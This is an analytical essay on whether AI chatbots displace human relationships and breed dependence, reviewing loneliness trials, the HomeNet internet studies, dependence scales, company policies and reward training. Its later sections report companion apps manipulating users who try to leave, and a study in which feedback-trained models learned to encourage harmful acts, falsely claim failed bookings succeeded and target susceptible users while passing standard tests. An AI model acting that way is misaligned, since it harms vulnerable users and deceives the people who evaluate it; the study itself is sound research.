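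Relief from loneliness is worth having even if it lasts only an evening, especially for someone with nobody to call. Its value is less clear for someone who could call a friend. De Freitas and colleagues describe loneliness as a state that motivates people to seek company, so a chatbot that eases it might remove a user's reason to call, or it might make her calm enough to do so. The experiments measured how people felt but did not track whom they spoke to afterwards.

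To find out why the companion helped, the researchers gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. An assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional responses reduced it by 2.1. Loneliness rose by a negligible 0.5 among people whose chatbot handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Participants also rated how much they felt heard, meaning that the chatbot seemed to understand them and pay attention. The average rating out of 100 was 71 for the companion, 25 for the general assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot.

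In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for 6.1 points of the companion's 6.6-point advantage over the assistant. That estimate is less secure than the advantage itself, because people gave both ratings after the same conversation, and someone who enjoyed it might have answered both favourably. The random assignment does show that the caring manner made a difference. However, the researchers produced that manner with written instructions and did not train the companion to bring people back. Their results support the claim that a chatbot can comfort people, but don't show how it would behave after training on a continued-use reward.

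The idea for the research came from an interview with Replika's chief executive and investors, who said that lonely people used the app and that it helped them. De Freitas and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest, registered their experiments in advance and published their data. The interview may have influenced their choice of question more than their results, since both the interviewees' claim and the experiments were about loneliness. In the newspaper essay *Can AI make us less lonely?*, De Freitas accepts that people reasonably fear companions will turn users into shut-ins, but urges readers to "keep an open mind on any tool that helps at all".

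The most serious benefit that users report is suicide prevention. In the survey by Maples and colleagues, 30 students, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. At the time, in late 2021, the app immediately directed users who mentioned suicidal thoughts to crisis lines and other human help.

Nobody can check what the thirty students would have done without Replika, and the survey had no comparison group. It covered only people who had used the app for over a month, so it missed anyone who had quickly given up on it, as well as any student who had died. Maples and colleagues recruited from a list of Replika's users, which suggests some cooperation from the company, although they stated in a correction that the funding came from a Stanford seed grant. The thirty unprompted accounts justify a proper study, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many deaths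 such apps prevent or cause.

### Rehearsal and other relationships

An assistant adds to human relationships most directly when it helps someone deal with another person. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might offer practice scenarios or a pep talk to a user preparing for a tough conversation with their boss. The woman who has quarrelled with her brother could similarly rehearse a call to him. If she then made the call, the rehearsal would have increased both her use of the assistant and her human contact.

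*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers by Common Sense Media, an organisation that studies children's use of media, in which 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. In the same survey, a third had chosen an AI companion over a real person to discuss something important or serious.

Maples and colleagues examined students' answers about Replika for effects on their other relationships. Thirty students credited Replika with preventing suicide. Among the others, 23% said it stimulated their contact with people, 8% said it displaced that contact, and the rest reported neither. Among the thirty, 37% reported stimulation and 13% reported displacement. These figures support the view that assistants add to human relationships, but people probably notice a conversation that went better more easily than the calls they gradually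 stopped making.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without the app, reported better well-being, and felt more connected to their university. The last result matters because it concerns something outside the app. But students who receive a new app and regular attention from researchers may report improvement whatever the app does, and students can feel more connected to a university without seeing more of their friends. Other trials lasting several weeks have found no such gain. Because the app focused on wellness, the study is also weak evidence about products whose developers favor designs that bring users back.

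In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) examined whether the people most attached to an AI system are also the worst off. They analysed survey answers from 467 British and American adults who used chatbots socially, three-quarters of whom named a general-purpose model as their companion. They used a statistical method to sort respondents into five groups, from people who treated the chatbot as little more than a tool to an "intimate-bonded" group, 6.5% of the sample. The groups that felt closer to the chatbot generally also valued it more for practical purposes, which fits the defenders' claim that people become attached to things that are useful to them.

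The group that treated AI most like a tool scored 2.7 out of 7 for how far they felt that using it met their need for closeness and care, while the most bonded group scored 6.0. Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in these scores but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The most bonded group was the least lonely, at 2.6, and the most tool-like group was the loneliest, at 4.1, but loneliness did not fall steadily across the groups in between.

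These results suggest that the most attached users are not always the loneliest. They do not show that attachment made anyone less lonely, because people were surveyed only once and less lonely people may form such bonds more easily. The bonded group contained only about thirty people, all volunteers who were still using a chatbot. The group also scored high on closeness partly because closeness was measured by asking people how interacting with the AI affected their sense of connection.

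### Distress that comes before dependence

Defenders can argue that dependent users who are anxious or depressed were distressed before they became dependent. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, in a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* also describes a one-way effect, partly explained by the wish to escape problems and have social contact.

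This is evidence of selection, and a reason to be cautious about blaming assistants for the unhappiness of their heaviest users. It is weaker evidence that dependence is harmless. A teenager might stop confiding in her friends without becoming more depressed, at least during the study period, and measures of anxiety and depression would not show the change. The finding is also compatible with the incentive argument, since it means distressed teenagers are more likely to become dependent.

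### Whether the market punishes harm

In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI said it wanted people to use ChatGPT for what they need "and then get back to your life". It added that "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will "subscribe for the long haul". OpenAI also announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions and promised that ChatGPT would help users think through decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, without deciding for them.

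Subscriptions give this argument some support. In the example of Refer and Hold, the assistant earned a point for every conversation, but a subscriber who writes twice as often pays the same fee. A company interested only in fees would prefer whichever policy kept more people subscribed, so it would lose money from dependence only if dependence made people cancel.

For that to happen, customers also have to notice the harm and blame the assistant for it. If the woman gradually stops calling her sister, she may blame the quarrel with their brother instead. The sister loses something too, but she can't cancel the subscription because she isn't the customer.

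Customers can also turn against a company that weakens their bond with a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a backlash on Reddit after Replika removed erotic roleplay, and a milder one after OpenAI moved ChatGPT users to GPT-5. It also cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all of them used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One chatbot said, "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment with the general public, such tactics increased engagement. Competition had evidently not eliminated these tactics, although a company that sells a general-purpose assistant to employers and schools may have more to lose by using them.

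OpenAI's measures also have a gap. Someone who can't sleep without opening the app for five minutes every night looks like a success on both measures, because she spends little time there and returns daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two months after the statement, the company's internal goal was to have more people use ChatGPT each day.

### Adults choosing their own attachments

People become attached to pets, celebrities and fictional characters, and others rarely think they have a right to interfere. Defenders of AI companions ask for the same tolerance. If a man prefers an evening with Replika to one with his colleagues, his preference deserves some weight even if a psychologist would advise against it.

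Muldoon and Parke (2025) object in *Cruel companionship* that emotionally manipulative design encourages attachments to companions that can never be genuinely reciprocal or respect the user's autonomy. The lack of reciprocity is not a decisive objection, since people may knowingly accept a one-sided attachment, as a celebrity's admirers do. Manipulation is a better objection because it affects whether the choice is the user's own. De Freitas and colleagues quote Replika's page in Apple's app store, which described the companion as one that "genuinely cares about you", so anyone who believed it chose an attachment based on false information.

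A small study suggests that learning a chatbot's hidden goals can change how people see their relationship with it. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with a companion called Day, which followed undisclosed conversational goals. When the researchers revealed the goals in interviews, some participants felt empowered and others became disenchanted. If a company that selects its assistant for return visits told users so, those who stayed would have a stronger claim to have chosen freely. Disclosure would do less for someone whose preferences the assistant had already changed, as in the example of Bob, and the argument from adult choice does not cover the teenagers who use these products.

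## The case that convenience displaces people even without such a reward

An assistant could reduce human contact even if nobody grew attached to it and its developer never tracked return visits. Suppose the woman caring for her mother has no quarrel to discuss and asks the assistant only practical questions, such as which of her mother's tablets should be taken with food. A year earlier she would have rung her sister to ask, and they might have gone on to talk about their brother. Now the assistant gives her a correct answer in ten seconds, so she has no reason to ring.

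Zhao and colleagues apply this reasoning to general-purpose assistants. People often talk to others when choosing a product or looking for ideas at work, even though these aren't social activities in themselves, and even brief exchanges can add to a sense of belonging. An assistant can replace the person someone would have asked, or take over a whole task that used to involve other people. They also allow for the opposite effect, because an assistant that saves time leaves its user more time to spend with friends.

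### Displacement by a helpful answer

In the example of Refer and Hold, the harm came from rewarding conversations. Suppose a developer drops that reward and trains the model only on whether raters find each reply helpful. Both the rater and the woman asking about tablets will prefer a correct answer over advice to ring her sister. Training then makes direct answers more common, even with γ at 0 and no data on later visits. Removing continued use from the reward might bring back the referral in the conversation about the quarrel, but not the call about the tablets. A more accurate assistant would displace more of these calls, because people could trust it with more of their questions.

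People also have their own reasons to ask a machine first. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, review research on the drawbacks of asking a colleague for help. The person asking admits that she can't solve the problem alone, risks looking incompetent and may feel that she owes a favour. Asking an AI assistant avoids most of this. In one study they describe, people who sought help from AI instead of colleagues felt more autonomous and less indebted, which led them to seek more help from AI later. The habit can therefore grow stronger even if the model doesn't change.

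Chow and colleagues asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI, and to rate how likely they would then be to seek help from colleagues. Across 2,444 ratings, people were less inclined to ask for help after tasks involving AI, especially brainstorming. This reluctance was weaker when colleagues could see how the person was using the AI. The ratings measure intentions in imagined situations, and people may have been less inclined to ask only because the AI had already solved the problem. Chow and colleagues also cite research with mixed results, in which frequent use of AI at work was associated with loneliness but also increased employees' need for company, and they then helped their colleagues more.

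Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, describes the same shift among its own staff. Questions that used to go to colleagues now go to Claude first, and some employees report fewer chances for mentorship. One said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." This person lost those conversations because of other people's choices. Staff at an AI company probably use assistants far more than most workers do, so their experience is a poor guide to how common the loss is.

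Asking other people fewer questions is not always a loss. The blind and low-vision people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) used AI for tasks that had once required a friend, a relative or a bystander, and they valued the independence. They still preferred to ask a person about high-stakes matters such as money and medicine. They also said that relying less on others for routine tasks helped them keep up their relationships, because they could save their requests for occasions that needed a human. A fall in the number of questions people ask each other is therefore not enough to show that convenience displaces relationships. Those questions must also have led to company that people valued and did not find elsewhere.

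### The internet paradox

Researchers faced a similar problem when the internet entered people's homes. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut, Sara Kiesler and others at Carnegie Mellon University gave computers and internet access to 93 families in Pittsburgh for a project called HomeNet. Software recorded how long each person spent online, how much email they handled and how many websites they visited. Surveys at the start and in May 1997 measured loneliness, depressive symptoms, stress, family communication, and the size of each person's local and distant social circles.

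*Internet paradox* (1998) reported the team's first results, for 169 people in 73 households. People who used the internet more became lonelier and reported more stress and symptoms of depression. Their social circles shrank, and they talked less with their families. The researchers later described these effects as small but reliable. They called the result a paradox because participants used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually does people good.

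In a Q&A from the Markle Foundation, Kraut suggested that the harm came from what people gave up to go online. Weak ties, such as those with strangers in a chat room, take less effort than strong ties with family and close friends. People don't have to be in the same place at the same time, and either side can drop the relationship if it doesn't work out. Kraut worried that "the easy is driving out the good". He thought television showed how this could happen against people's own preferences. Adults watched it for more than two hours a day and spent less than an hour visiting and talking with friends, even though they much preferred being with friends.

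This explanation doesn't require a system that is rewarded for people's attachment. William Scherlis, another member of the team, pointed out that email, newsgroups and the web began as tools for sharing technical information. Email programs in 1995 did not adapt based on whether users came back. If they still reduced users' contact with other people, HomeNet is a closer precedent for the argument from convenience than an app tuned for engagement.

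Kraut also observed that people can't easily report what they are giving up, so he compared heavy users with light ones. Surveys that ask users of assistants about their other relationships have the same problem.

The findings made national headlines, according to *The Impact of Internet use*, but the study had no randomly chosen group without internet access. Kraut argued that repeated surveys ruled out the explanation that lonely people used the internet more. But adjusting for loneliness at the start does not account for a teenager who fell out with his friends six months later and went online because of it. The families also had more to lose than most people because they began with unusually strong social ties, and less to gain because few of their friends and relatives had internet access yet.

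### How the result changed

The researchers surveyed the families again in February 1998. In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues compare the original findings with results for the 208 people who completed at least two of the three surveys.

| Outcome | With more internet use, first 12–18 months | With more internet use, over 2–3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Local social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
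| Distant social circle | Shrank | No overall effect |
| Family communication | Fell | No overall effect |
| Stress | Rose | Rose |
| Depressive symptoms | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Loneliness | Rose | Rose at first, then no effect |

In the nine months between the second and third surveys, the link between internet use and depressive symptoms reversed, and the link with loneliness disappeared.

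The team also followed a new sample of people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television, surveying them three times between February 1998 and February 1999. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, published in 2002, reports a sample of 406 people, while Kiesler and colleagues reported 446 in an earlier chapter. The researchers had planned a randomized experiment, offering free internet service to half of the households that had bought computers and $225 to the rest. Within six months, 84% of the households that received money had gone online, compared with 94% of those offered free service. The researchers abandoned the comparison and examined how outcomes changed with the amount of internet use people reported.

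This time the results were mostly good. People who used the internet more saw their local and distant social circles grow, spent more time face to face with friends and family, and became more trusting and more cheerful. They also reported more stress, knew less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there. More of the sample went online during the year, yet television was the only home pastime that people spent less time on overall. So new technology can take time away from something other than friends.

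Introverts and extraverts fared differently, which the average effects did not show. Kiesler and colleagues had compared two hypotheses. Under "social compensation", people who were introverted or short of support would gain most, because they could find online what they lacked at home. Under "rich get richer", the gains would go to people who were already sociable and well supported. The results fit the second hypothesis better, as extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely and gained self-esteem, while introverts who used it more became lonelier and lost self-esteem.

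*Internet Paradox Revisited* also concludes that people with more social support had better outcomes and people with less had worse ones. The results in the chapter back this half of the conclusion less strongly, since social support made a significant difference only to family communication and computer skill, not to loneliness.

These findings cast some doubt on the claim that assistants mainly help people who have nobody else, since many people had similar hopes for the internet. But the parallel isn't exact, because Kiesler and colleagues suggest that sociable people may have the skills to get support from others online, and a shy person doesn't need those skills to get a sympathetic reply from an assistant. Introverts might therefore do better with assistants than they did with chat rooms, at least during the conversation.

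### The stimulation hypothesis and the Facebook experiment

Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter, who study young people's use of media, tested displacement against the rival stimulation hypothesis, which holds that communicating online leads people to spend more time with existing friends and so strengthens those friendships. The increase in face-to-face contact among the computer and television buyers fits this hypothesis. It applies only if those friends are online too, which may be why the HomeNet families had no such increase in 1995 and 1996.

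A service that connects friends can reduce the time they spend together, even after nearly all of them have joined. Facebook should have been a favourable case for stimulation, since by the late 2010s most users could find their friends there. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized experiment in which people deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time offline, both socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. Their subjective well-being improved, but they knew less about the news.

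After the experiment, people used Facebook less and valued it less than before. Allcott and colleagues infer that traditional measures may overstate how much users benefit. That weakens the case for treating return visits to an assistant as proof that it helps, since people may not know how well they would manage without a product until they try. But the experiment can't show how much of Facebook's effect came from convenience. Facebook sells advertising and gains from longer use, so its design may account for some of the time people got back by leaving.

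### How far the precedent applies to assistants

Kiesler and colleagues think the harm faded mainly because the internet changed. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled, so a heavy user could reach more of her own friends and relatives online. Wider adoption of assistants doesn't make people easier to reach in this way. If the woman's sister starts using one, the sister is no easier to reach and may stop calling with questions. A stranger in a chat room could also become a friend, and Tridas Mukophadhyay, another of the HomeNet researchers, expected people who liked each other online to want to meet. Someone talking to an assistant has no other person to meet.

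The recovery may instead have come from changes in the families, who had had two or three years to get used to the internet. The follow-up couldn't separate this from changes in the internet itself. If the harm faded because the novelty wore off or because people learned when to log off, the same could happen with assistants. Kiesler and colleagues favour changes in the internet as the explanation because the new sample, which had had much less time to adapt, showed similarly good results. However, that sample contained fewer teenagers and fewer computer novices, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

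Using an assistant can also save time. A chat room can take up a whole evening, but a quick answer about tablets leaves the woman with more time than a phone call would have. So practical use of an assistant doesn't fit well with the idea that an hour spent on a device is an hour taken from friends. The argument from convenience needs only the weaker claim that people see less of each other when they have fewer reasons to get in touch. People won't necessarily spend the time they save with each other, as the extra television watching in the Facebook experiment suggests.

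A sceptic could reply that people long ago began taking most of these questions to search engines instead of friends and relatives. Someone who would have looked up a recipe online in 2015 loses no conversation by asking ChatGPT for it now. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that earlier technologies also let people manage alone, but argue that assistants extend this to a much wider range of activities. A search engine could find a template for a difficult letter, but it couldn't read the woman's draft and tell her that the second paragraph sounded angry. She would have needed a person for that, and she might have explained to them why she was angry. How much contact assistants displace depends on how many of their conversations would otherwise have needed a person.

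Kraut also co-authored two recent studies that point towards displacement. In the randomized trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up assistants for two weeks became less lonely than the control group. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that people who engaged more heavily with companion chatbots had less in-person contact. Neither result may hold for long, since the findings of Kraut's earlier HomeNet research changed within a few years as people and the technology adapted, though a change might not be for the better again.

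HomeNet also suggests that an average effect could hide large differences between users. The woman's sister may ring every Sunday regardless of what the assistant can answer, so losing the call about tablets would do little harm to their relationship. A new employee who knows nobody may meet most of his colleagues by asking them how things work, so he has more to lose from a tool that can tell him. Chow and colleagues found a similar difference in their experiment, where the relationships of employees who managed nobody were more vulnerable than those of managers.

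## When reliance on an assistant becomes harmful dependence

If a woman writes to ChatGPT every night, two people can agree about everything she does and still disagree about whether she has a problem. Those who think rewarding assistants for continued use breeds dependence may point to how often she writes, how fond of the assistant she has become, or how upset she would be to lose it. Defenders of assistants correctly reply that people also use many good things often, grow fond of them, and would be upset to lose them.

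Heavy reliance, affection and distress at a loss can all be healthy. A short-sighted man wears his glasses all day and can barely cross the road without them, and this does him no harm. People feel affection for close friends and rearrange their weeks to see them. A patient may cry when her doctor of twenty years retires, which mostly shows that he was a good doctor.

Each of these comparisons also has a bad version. Glasses with an old prescription give their owner headaches, a doctor may keep renewing sleeping pills that stopped working years ago, and a friend may sulk whenever she sees anyone else. The hours, the fondness and the grief could be the same in both versions. Five questions do better at telling them apart:

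1. Does the use still help?
2. Can the person stop?
3. Have other relationships or abilities shrunk because of it?
4. Do accurate beliefs about the system sustain the attachment?
5. Would the person endorse the use on reflection?

No single question settles whether reliance is harmful. Being unable to stop, for example, doesn't prove harm, since short-sighted people can't stop wearing their glasses and are fine. The degree of harm depends mainly on whether the use still helps and how much it has harmed the rest of the user's life. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, which draws on relationship science, emphasizes the second factor, describing unhealthy dependence as the kind that detracts from a user's other relationships and interests. The remaining questions are whether the user can notice the harm and end it.

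The third question is about displacement, so it leaves out contact that a person had already lost. The question about beliefs matters because some products encourage false ones. For example, Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, warns people deleting their accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared," among other things (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*).

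Whether people would approve of their reliance on reflection is the hardest criterion to test because, as with Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example, using the assistant may itself have produced the approval. Asking them again after two weeks without the assistant would help, although nobody's judgment is ever completely neutral.

### Two users with equal hours

Suppose Ruth and Martin each talk to the same assistant for an hour a night. Ruth looks after a husband with dementia, and Martin lives alone after a divorce.

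| Question | Ruth | Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Does it still help? | She plans the next day's care and sleeps better | He goes over the divorce again and goes to bed more upset |
| Can the person stop? | She skipped two weeks when her daughter visited | He has deleted the app twice and reinstalled it within days |
| Has anything shrunk because of it? | She still goes to choir and asks friends there about respite care | He gave up a weekly pub quiz to have the evening free |
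| Are the beliefs accurate? | She knows the program doesn't miss her | He thinks it would be lonely without him |
| Would the person endorse it? | Yes, and she said so during the two weeks off | In the mornings he wishes he had never started |

A reward for daily visits gives Ruth and Martin nearly the same score, with Martin's slightly higher because he never takes a fortnight off. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the general point that people who use an assistant a similar amount can be using it for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance or as a central way of managing their emotions.

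Most people will fall between these two. If Martin slept well after his conversations but had still given up the quiz, someone could defend this as a reasonable trade. It would then matter a good deal whether he thought the program was lonely and he was keeping it company.

### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers can't examine thousands of people this closely, so they use scales, in which people rate how well a set of statements describes them. Affective-dependence scales come from research on couples and measure emotional need for a partner and distress at being apart. An item adapted to an assistant might read "I feel lost when I can't talk to it". This measures separation distress, which *Human-AI attachment* lists as a sign of a strong bond, along with seeking the AI out when upset and finding comfort in it.

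Problematic-use scales mostly measure whether people can control their use and what consequences it has. Some adapt questionnaires about social media or smartphones, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. On the widely used Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, people rate how often in the past year they have felt an urge to use social media more and more, tried to cut down without success, or used it so much that their job or studies suffered. With "a chatbot" in place of "social media", these items would roughly measure whether a person can stop using the chatbot and what harm the use has done.

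The scoping review warns that scales built on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, meaning reliance on a tool to get things done. An accountant who lost access to her assistant on the day of a tax deadline would be restless and irritable even if she had no emotional attachment to it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research in which users without access to AI felt a sense of "incompleteness", which some researchers read as evidence of an emotional bond. But people who have lost their glasses might well report the same feeling without having any such bond.

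*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes Kasturiratna and Hartanto's AI Attachment Scale, which they developed with 1,259 people. The scale's 15 items distinguish emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Ruth could score high on closeness and low on substitution, a difference that a single total would hide. But even a high substitution score can't show whether the assistant displaced human contact or filled an existing gap.

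The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again, depend on partly separate systems in the brain. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food but still showed the usual signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. Berridge and Robinson argue that in addiction, wanting grows while liking stays flat or falls. Researchers can look for this pattern in users of assistants by asking them separately how much they enjoyed each conversation and how strongly they feel drawn to the next one. Martin's urge to open the app has outlasted his enjoyment of it. That is a warning sign, but a weak one on its own, because people also rely on useful things they don't enjoy, such as glasses.

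Studies use terms loosely, which makes their results hard to compare. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 51 papers and concluded that reliance, attachment, problematic use and dependence refer to different processes. Of the 22 papers that reported original data, Yan rated 16 as lower-leverage evidence and six as moderate.

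### Whether to call it addiction

Some users describe themselves as addicted. Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for discussions of chatbot addiction posted between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, and kept 334 posts and comments in which people described their own experience. They sorted the symptoms using the psychologist Mark Griffiths's model, in which a behavioural addiction has six components. At least one symptom was mentioned in 197 of the entries.

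| Griffiths' component | Meaning | Entries, out of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | 109 |
| Conflict | It interferes with work, study or other activities | 63 |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | 45 |
| Withdrawal | Stopping brings on bad feelings | 38 |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | 28 |
| Tolerance | It takes more and more to get the same effect | None listed |

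One user described deleting the app and downloading it again, and feeling physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. In 13 of 28 entries about trying to break the habit, users called the attempt helpful. Shen and colleagues conclude that chatbot addiction is an emerging kind of behavioural addiction.

Their evidence is too weak for that. They searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only people who thought they were addicted, so they can't say how common the problem is. They also used Griffiths' components as a guide to draw up their categories, which made some match between the posts and his model likely, yet tolerance, one of those components, is still missing. Nobody examined the users or verified what they wrote.

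The largest group of these people, with 125 entries, was absorbed in role play with fictional characters, while 86 entries described attachment to a companion and 13 described compulsive questioning. Most of these people were also not confiding in a general-purpose assistant. The groups may need different help. All four companion users who reported trying to build real connections found it useful, and none of the three role players who reported trying it did, but seven people are far too few to establish a difference.

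Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) challenged the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. Shen and colleagues later offered their examples partly in reply to critics who see too little evidence of harm to people's daily lives. *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use* describes a related theory that apparent addiction may be an ordinary change in how people communicate and entertain themselves.

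A 2026 review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* supports the sceptics. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots, including the survey of student Replika users by Maples and colleagues. They found that people form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct addiction. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes the strict standard they applied. Under this standard, a true attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses painfully when apart. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm.

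The review's original search records were lost, so the team rebuilt its list of studies and does not claim that the list is complete. The twelve studies fail to establish an addiction, but they don't rule one out.

The reviewers have the stronger argument about diagnosis, but the diagnosis matters less than the dispute suggests. Most people have a true attachment to a parent or partner and benefit from it, so proof that users attach to chatbots in the same way would not prove harm. The 63 entries that describe conflict with work, study or other activities are reports of harm, whatever a clinician would call the condition. If Martin has given up his friends for something that makes him miserable, he has a problem even if he meets none of the criteria for an addiction.

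### Grief when a companion changes

Companies sometimes alter or withdraw an AI system that people have grown attached to. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such events between February 2023 and May 2026, from the closure of the companion app Soulmate to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. For 19 of them, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums devoted to the products. They used software trained on earlier posts to estimate how much of each day's writing expressed anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and other distress.

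In simplified form, their model of the expected level of distress on day *t* is

α + βt + λx + D(θ + ψt)

where α is the usual level, β the trend before the change, and x the same measure in three unrelated forums, which helps to account for events that upset everyone. D is 0 before the change and 1 from the day it happens, so θ is the immediate jump and ψ any later change in the trend. Across events, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts jumped, and so did the emotional intensity of grief-related language. Several kinds of distress, including loneliness and suicidal expression, rose more when the change took away something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role play.

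This is good evidence that product changes can hurt people, but the size of the average effect is uncertain. Apart from complete losses of access, the list includes only events that users had already reacted badly to. The mix of people posting on the forums may also have changed, since distressed users have more reason to post on the day a companion disappears.

The distress may not be a sign of dependence. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens the grief and anger after Replika removed erotic role play to withdrawal, but people who lose a friend also grieve, and nobody takes this as proof that the friendship was bad for them. Part of the distress may also reflect how the company behaved. Do and colleagues found that several outcomes were worse when the company gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. Similarly, patients take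 a doctor's retirement better if he hands over their notes and recommends a successor.

How people cope later would be more informative than their initial reaction. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that the problem is a lasting inability to adapt to losing a particular AI relationship, over and above the strength of the bond. Do and colleagues followed the forums for only 14 days after each change, too short to distinguish grief that fades from distress that persists. They also measured whole communities, so they can't tell whether the people who grieved had been better or worse off with the companion.

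### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing how the company wants its assistant to behave, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

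*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) defines a category of emotional reliance that separates healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The estimate that 0.15% of users show potentially heightened attachment is based on this category.

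OpenAI's definition is easier to apply at scale because it refers to harms that users may mention in conversation, though it will miss Martin if he never brings up the pub quiz. Anthropic's definition requires guessing what someone would think on reflection, but it can cover a person who has lost no friends and still wishes she could stop. The definitions differ most clearly in the case of a man who has dropped all his friends for an assistant and says he has never been happier. He meets OpenAI's definition, but whether he meets Anthropic's depends on how much his approval should count.

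## Whether models learn to hold users when reward depends on it

A reward for daily visits is almost the same for Ruth and Martin. We can't tell from this whether a model trained on it would learn to hold people like Martin, that is, to keep them talking when they would do better to stop or call a friend. Researchers have tested part of this by training models on simulated users, and companies have published some of what they did with real users. Other researchers have studied chatbots already on the market and tried to work out why they behave as they do.

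### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chat model learns when its reward comes from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers then updated the chat model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while many methods need a comparison between two replies. The updated model talked to more simulated users, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

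The researchers chose four situations in which a bad reply could earn a good rating.

| Situation | Why a bad reply earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | The user liked to hear encouragement | Encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | The user couldn't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
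| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards | Leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | The user liked agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model behaved well at the start, apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree about politics. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds, even though new behaviour can arise under this method only through random variation in the model's own replies. The same happened with larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

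Most people who confide in a therapist don't want encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Users whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement. The rest came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to distinguish the two kinds of user when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

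This matters for dependence because strongly attached users are also a small minority. A model that treats most people well can pass any test of its average behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, it scored no differently from the original model.

The researchers then tried two ways to prevent the harm. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged users from booking at all, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political tasks,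 it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through.

A filter of this kind would probably do even less for referral, since a reply that leaves one out contains nothing harmful to remove.

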